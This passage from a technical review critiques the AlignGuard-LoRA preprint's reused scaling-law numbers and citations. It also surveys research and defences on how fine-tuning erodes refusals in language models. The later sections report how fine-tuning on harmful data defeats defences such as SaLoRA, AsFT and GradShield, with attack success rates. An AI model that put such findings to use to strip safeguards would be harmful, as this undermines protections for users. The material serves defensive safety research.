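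The formula comes from work at Apple by Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They trained five GPT-2-style models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, using between 300,000 and 30 million tokens and mixing in varying amounts of the original pretraining data. They did 1,500 runs, 125 for each kind of text. Their formula has (1 + Bp)N in place of N, where p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture and B measures how much that data helps. They found that a 1% share was enough to prevent most of the forgetting, with almost no effect on the loss for the new text.

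Das and colleagues give fitted values for ordinary LoRA and AlignGuard-LoRA on the same 12 kinds of text. All 60 of their values for LoRA (α, β, A, E and the fit error for each kind of text) are identical to the ones that Bethune and colleagues published. For arXiv papers, for instance, both tables have 0.74, 0.30, 1523, 0.06 and 0.48.

The two sets of numbers are supposed to describe very different experiments. Bethune and colleagues updated all the weights of small models and explicitly left methods such as LoRA for future work. Das and colleagues describe LoRA on a much larger model, reported as having 13 billion parameters in the main text and 7 billion in the appendix. Independent fits to such different experiments are unlikely to agree to every printed digit on even a few rows. Without an explanation for the match, the LoRA columns can't serve as a measured baseline for AlignGuard-LoRA.

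The treatment of p makes the match harder to understand. Das and colleagues fix p at about 1% and say the factor (1 + Bp) can then be absorbed into A and E. For arXiv papers, B is 544, so absorbing the factor would divide A by 6.44^0.74, or about 4. A should fall from 1523 to roughly 384, but it is still 1523. For the mathematics data, B is 9135 and A should shrink about 28-fold, but it is also unchanged.

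The estimates of α are also a problem, because they require models of different sizes. With a single model, N never changes, so A/N^α is a constant. At 13 billion parameters, raising α by 0.01 and A by 26% gives the same curve. The experiment Das and colleagues describe therefore can't determine α and A separately, although their table gives both for every kind of text.

### What the fitted numbers imply

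Suppose one takes the table at face value and calculates the forgetting it predicts. For arXiv papers, with 80 million fine-tuning tokens and 13 billion parameters, the result is:

| | Ordinary LoRA | AlignGuard-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| β | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| A | 1523 | 1280 |
| Data-dependent term, A·D^β/N^α | 0.0117 | 0.0174 |
| E | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Total rise in loss | 0.072 | 0.057 |

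AlignGuard-LoRA has the lower total, but only because E is lower. The part that grows with the amount of data is about 48% larger, and the curve is also steeper at this point, so the table doesn't support the claim that AlignGuard-LoRA flattens forgetting on arXiv papers. Using 7 billion parameters instead of 13 billion hardly changes the comparison.

A means little by itself when the exponents also change. AlignGuard-LoRA's A is 16% lower, but its α is also 0.04 lower, which multiplies the data-dependent term by 2.5 at this model size. Das and colleagues call the changes in the exponents minor and emphasise the fall in A. They list the largest token budgets for four other kinds of text. By the same calculation, AlignGuard-LoRA has a larger data-dependent term on StackExchange and OpenWebText2, and a smaller one on Enron emails and Wikipedia. The exponents are given to only two decimal places,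 so the sizes of these differences are rough.

Das and colleagues also propose a version of the law for AlignGuard-LoRA that multiplies N by (1 + Γr), where r is the strength of the penalties and Γ is a fitted constant. If Γr were above about 0.76, the data-dependent term for arXiv papers would be lower than LoRA's. But the table has no values for Γ, and the caption for the plotted curves gives the formula without this factor for both methods. Γ also can't be separated from A because there is only one model size.

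E produces the whole advantage on arXiv papers, but it may have little to do with safety or the new data. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining usually ends with a very low rate, and resuming at a higher one undoes some of the benefit, even if the model continues on its original data. A penalty that holds the weights near their starting point could plausibly reduce this effect, but so could a lower learning rate.

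Some of the summaries also overstate the table. A falls by 5% to 16% across the 12 kinds of text, but Das and colleagues give the reduction as 20–38% in the FAQ and write in the appendix that A falls "often by over 40–50%". They list EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, among the examples of reductions of up to 50%, but its 5% fall is the smallest in the table.

The fit errors measure how far the fitted curve lies from the observed losses. A model that forgot a great deal in a regular pattern would therefore have a very low error, but Das and colleagues interpret a lower error as better retention. They also treat an error above 0.5 as a sign of an unstable fit, and four of the LoRA rows exceed that threshold. In Bethune and colleagues' table these numbers are percentages, so 0.5 means half of one percent, which is a very good fit.

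### References, code and stated limitations

Das and colleagues credit the forgetting law to a 2022 paper by Daniel Bethune, Yiding Liu and Colin Raffel. But the formula, including the factor for injected pretraining data, and all the coefficients match those in a 2025 paper by Louis Bethune and five different co-authors.

Other entries in the reference list are also hard to match with the literature. *When safety forgets* and *Chained alignment in LLMs* have different authors but the same preprint number, so at least one of the entries must be wrong. The text and appendix cite OR-Bench in three different ways, and one of the citations leads to a paper about adversarial dialogue. The list credits a 2023 paper on removing safety from Llama 2 with LoRA to a Lermen and four co-authors, but none of those four worked on the paper by Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish. It also credits a 2024 paper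 on how overlapping data erodes safety to an Andrew Hsiung. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar subject, but its first author is Lei Hsiung and its title is different, so the two may be unrelated.

These errors don't cast doubt on whether the problem the preprint addresses is real, since Qi and colleagues independently demonstrated it experimentally. They matter more where Das and colleagues cite earlier work instead of giving evidence, for example for the claim that refusals lie in directions of high Fisher curvature.

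Released code could answer many of these questions, including which data the Fisher matrix uses and whether the components come from one update or two. Das and colleagues say they have open-sourced the implementation and released DriftCheck under a Creative Commons licence. A copy of the page for *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, showed no linked model, dataset or demonstration, but they may have added links later or hosted the files elsewhere. There is no known independent replication of the main results, although Marchenko Breneur and colleagues have run the method as a baseline for their own method.

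Das and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested one model of one architecture, and they warn that the method is sensitive to its settings and that Fisher estimation becomes computationally demanding for larger models. They describe refusal and toxicity rates as coarse measures that can miss manipulative or deceptive answers. They also say that splitting the update is a simplification because it treats safety and task learning as separable. A medical assistant, for instance, has to express uncertainty and still be helpful, and they expect that a hard split may work poorly when safety and task learning develop together.

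## Whether safety can be separated from task learning, and what other defences do

AlignGuard-LoRA can work well only if refusals depend mainly on a few weight directions and a model can learn a new task without changing its weights much along them. Even if a few directions control refusals, the model may also need them for ordinary tasks.

### Evidence that few directions matter

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue from theory and experiments that safety is concentrated in this way. They measure a safety skill by the average log-probability the model assigns to the ideal answers on that skill's data. Like Batra and colleagues, they define the Fisher matrix F on safety data, so a small update δ lowers this measure by about ½δᵀFδ.

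Benign fine-tuning damages refusals, so real updates are evidently not random with respect to safety. If F has only d large eigenvalues, most random updates should be harmless, because on average only d/n of a random update's squared length lies in the d sensitive directions, where n is the number of weights. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that share is one part in 7 million.

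Springer and colleagues computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels. They compressed the gradient of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers by random projection and found that a few eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix dominated. This is partly due to the sample size, since a Fisher matrix estimated from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, however many directions safety depends on. The steep fall within those 100 is evidence that safety depends on few directions, but neural networks often show steep falls on other data too. Springer and colleagues don't test whether the fall is specific to safety data, but Guo and colleagues' comparison with science questions supports their interpretation.

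### How training can bend towards them

Springer and colleagues then argue that an update can start in a safe direction and still end up damaging refusals. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss at the aligned weights, ∇g the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move, and P the projection onto the sensitive directions. Their "Alignment Instability Condition" has three parts:

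1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The top d eigenvalues of F are each at least λ, and all the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The new task's gradient starts almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions: ‖F^½P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ, with γ above zero.

After training for time t, the weights have moved by −tg + ½t²(∇g)g, plus smaller terms. The tg term produces almost no movement along the sensitive directions, so most of that movement comes from the t² term. Alignment loss grows with the square of the distance moved along those directions, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

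A two-weight example, which is not from the paper, shows how this happens. Suppose the new task's loss is −x + xy and refusals depend only on y. The gradient starts at (−1, 0), so training at first moves only x. Once x is above zero, making y negative lowers the loss further, and y reaches about −t²/2 after training time t. It is −0.005 at t = 0.1 and −0.02 at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time therefore moves y four times as far and, with damage proportional to y², does sixteen times the damage.

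The theory assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal safety answers (an appendix relaxes this), that the losses are smooth, and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. It covers only early training. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the theory also requires the coupling to be stronger than the effect of the rotation.

The proof of the t⁴ law has a gap. Its lower bound is a t⁴ term minus an error of order t³, and for small t the error can be larger than the t⁴ term. A more careful proof may still give the same exponent. If the first step has no effect on the safety answers, those answers change in proportion to t², and the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the square of that change, which is t⁴. But the size of the effect would then depend on more than γ.

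For their main experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, ranging from dialogue summaries to openly harmful answers. An automated judge rated the models' answers to 520 harmful prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. For each finished update δ, they calculated an overlap score, δᵀFδ, where F is the safety Fisher matrix. In full fine-tuning, the more damaging datasets generally had higher overlap scores, with one exception. In LoRA, overlap did not clearly track harmfulness.

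The LoRA result raises doubts about AlignGuard-LoRA, whose Fisher penalty is essentially this overlap score used as a training loss. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may shift the leading directions themselves, or that curvature matters more under LoRA's constraints.

Springer and colleagues did not measure γ or how alignment loss grew over time. A high overlap score at the end of training isn't evidence that the gradient bent towards the sensitive directions, because it could have pointed towards them from the start. The damage from benign data also varied widely between models. LoRA training on school mathematics raised Qwen's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama's went from 1.11 to 1.10. They nevertheless write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

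They conclude that a projection computed once gives only temporary protection, and they list AlignGuard-LoRA among the first-order constraints that break easily. However, their theorem describes training without any constraint. In the two-weight example, a method that removed the y part of every step would keep y at zero indefinitely. A fixed projection fails instead because the sensitive directions may change as x changes, so the projection would remove the wrong part of each step.

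A soft penalty slows the bending but does not stop it. If y has a Fisher value of 9 and λ_A is 0.25, y reaches −0.18 at t = 1 instead of −0.54. Refreshing the projection occasionally would help if the directions turn slowly, but Springer and colleagues did not measure how fast they turn, and AlignGuard-LoRA's schedule allows only a few corrections per run.

### Whether useful tasks need the same directions

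Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions that affect safety but not useful abilities, and found none. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. To get candidate directions, they subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version, or of a version trained only on safe answers. They then took the leading singular vectors of the difference, which are the directions in which the weights changed most.

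They first fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate directions. That part made up about the same share of the update's squared length in both cases, and random directions captured just as much. But the leading directions tended to preserve more of an update's effect, whether that was better mathematics or more harmful answers. The differences could be small. With 75% of the directions kept, Llama 3.2 1B scored 3.66 out of 5 for harmfulness with the leading directions and 3.56 with random ones.

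Next, they trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data and tried to filter out the harm by removing the candidate directions. This lowered mathematics accuracy and harmfulness together. One comparison in their tables hints at some separation. With a quarter of the directions kept, Qwen-2.5 7B had 75% accuracy whether those directions were leading or random, but its harmfulness was 1.56 with the leading directions and 1.40 with random ones.

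They also compared the dominant directions of whole updates. In the aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. Similarly, across 5,000 prompts per dataset, the models' internal activations for two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for mathematics prompts.

These tests cover only linear directions, and mathematics is the only useful task. The harmful updates come from training on harmful answers, which differs from accidental damage. The biggest limitation is that the directions in which alignment training moved the weights furthest may not be the ones to which refusals are most sensitive. If alignment training moved one weight by 10 with little effect on refusals and another by 0.1 with a large effect, the singular vectors would rank the first weight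 higher, while a safety Fisher matrix would rank the second higher.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Refusals may be sensitive to only a few directions, and useful tasks may need those directions too. Then the new task's gradient would overlap with them from the start, and alignment loss would grow as t², which is faster than t⁴ early in training. Protecting refusals would also reduce task performance somewhat. Measuring ‖Pg‖ with a safety Fisher matrix would show how often this overlap occurs, but Springer and colleagues don't report that measurement.

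*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang et al., 2026) argues that safety does occupy a distinct region. Bach and colleagues compared three models' losses on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. The correlation ranged from 0.85 to 0.995 for harmful content and from −0.47 to 0.86 for other kinds of text. They infer that fine-tuning leaves the structures behind safety largely intact.

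A high correlation only means that the harmful examples that were hardest for the model to predict are still the hardest. The model can have a high correlation and still refuse far less often than before. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation under LoRA was 0.995, but LoRA raised the share of harmful answers in the safety tests from 1.4% to 25.5%.

### Defences before, during and after training

Other methods for preserving safety act at different points, and most use safety data explicitly.

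GradShield, by Hu and colleagues, removes the training examples that would most lower a safety score. The score measures whether the model is more likely to begin its answer to a harmful prompt with "I" or with "Sure". To find these examples, the method compares the weight update that each example would cause with the gradient of the score. When 100 of 1,100 examples were harmful, this filtering cut the attack success rate from 98% to 1%. The method uses gradients from the original model, so it may miss damage that builds up through curvature. It would also help less if ordinary examples do similar damage whichever ones a developer chooses, as Guo and colleagues found.

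SaLoRA, from 2025, constrains the LoRA update during training. As Bach and colleagues describe it, a fixed safety module keeps the adapter's added features orthogonal to the model's original safety features, and the trainable weights start from values suited to the task. In their tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 8.1% of the time with SaLoRA, compared with 25.5% with plain LoRA.

*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardSpace, which also constrains the adapter. GuardSpace runs several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model and records X, the inputs that reach each layer. It initializes the adapter from the parts of the original weights that matter least for those prompts, then multiplies the adapter by a projection P that removes every direction present in X, so that BAPX = 0, where BA is the LoRA product. When Llama-2-7B-Chat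 was fine-tuned on a mathematics dataset with 10% harmful data mixed in, 3.6% of its answers were harmful, compared with 52% without the projection.

Springer and colleagues cite GuardSpace as an example of a "snapshot" defence, but the equation BAPX = 0 holds for any LoRA matrices A and B, so the adapted layers' outputs on the recorded prompts stay the same throughout training. The guarantee is weaker for new prompts and wherever the method treats small but non-zero directions as zero. In practice, harmful answers stayed near their minimum through eight passes over the data, whereas without the projection they rose above 20% after six or seven.

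GuardSpace's results also suggest that a model can learn a task using directions that harmful prompts barely activate. Its accuracy on the mathematics test was 28.0%, against 23.8% for plain LoRA. This is compatible with the overlapping activations that Ponkshe and colleagues found, because they compared the strongest directions, not the weak ones that GuardSpace uses. The harmful rate was 24.8% when 120 prompts were used to build the projection and 4.4% with 220.

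Safe LoRA, an earlier method from 2024, corrects the update after training and needs no data. It projects the LoRA update onto a subspace defined by the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, wherever the update departs strongly from that subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues found that subspaces of this kind carry general learning as well as safety. Safe LoRA still reduced Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers to 11.0% in Bach and colleagues' tests.

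Bach and colleagues' own method repairs the model after fine-tuning. It takes a step that makes harmful text less likely, and uses the curvature of the loss on task data to avoid directions that would damage the new skill. This reverses the roles in elastic weight consolidation by preserving the new task while learning safety. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the rate of harmful answers to 3.0%, while the loss on the fine-tuning task rose from 1.2 to 1.3.

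The same tests allow a direct comparison of several methods. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned each model on Dolly and measured the share of harmful answers to 382 prompts:

| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain LoRA | 25.5% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0% | not reported | 0.0% |
| SaLoRA | 8.1% | 3.4% | 0.0% |
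| Curvature-aware restoration | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

### Accidental drift and deliberate misuse

Accidental drift happens when refusals weaken as a side effect of training on ordinary data. In deliberate misuse, someone uses data that trains the model to give harmful answers, and a defence that works well against accidental drift can work poorly here.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested SaLoRA in both situations. They trained two models on 5,000 general instructions from Alpaca, then repeated the training with 250 harmful examples mixed in. They measured refusals on 100 harmful prompts:

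| Refusal rate | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82% | 100% |
| Benign data, plain LoRA | 95% | 99% |
| Benign data, SaLoRA | 99% | 99% |
| 5% harmful data, plain LoRA | 4% | 6% |
| 5% harmful data, SaLoRA | 16% | 12% |

In the benign tests, plain LoRA also raised Llama's refusal rate and lowered Qwen's by only one point, so SaLoRA had almost no drift to prevent. The results are therefore weak evidence that SaLoRA preserves safety, though Li and colleagues interpret them as support. With 100 prompts, the difference between 95% and 99% could easily be chance. Another possible reason for Llama's rise is that Alpaca contains some safety-related examples, which Qi and colleagues removed before their own tests. Bach and colleagues' results are better evidence that SaLoRA prevents accidental drift, because plain LoRA did substantial damage in their tests.

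After fine-tuning on harmful data, attack success was 84% for Llama and 88% for Qwen with SaLoRA, compared with 96% and 94% with plain LoRA. The improvement for Llama is probably real, but neither model remained safe.

The GuardSpace experiments show how quickly other defences weaken as the share of harmful data grows. They include AsFT, a 2025 method that penalises updates along harmful directions and so resembles AlignGuard-LoRA more closely than the projections do. The figures are the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on school mathematics:

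| Harmful share of training data | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 5% | 40.8% | 22.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 36.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 40.8% | 20.8% | 2.4% |

On clean data, the penalty did as well as GuardSpace's projection, but with 20% harmful data it allowed almost nine times as many harmful answers as the projection. This is expected because a penalty reduces how far weights move but sets no fixed limit. In the earlier example, a sensitive weight moved only 18% as far as it would have without the penalty. If harmful examples made that unpenalised distance five times as long, the weight would move 91% of the original distance, and the penalty would lose most of its effect.

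AlignGuard-LoRA's main results come from ordinary tasks such as summarisation, so they apply to accidental alignment drift. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data also has to expect harmful examples. Because it controls the training, it can enforce a projection or a filter. However, when 90% of the examples were harmful, attacks still succeeded 25% of the time after two rounds of filtering with GradShield. Users who train downloaded weights can skip any of these defences and can also undo the developer's earlier repairs.
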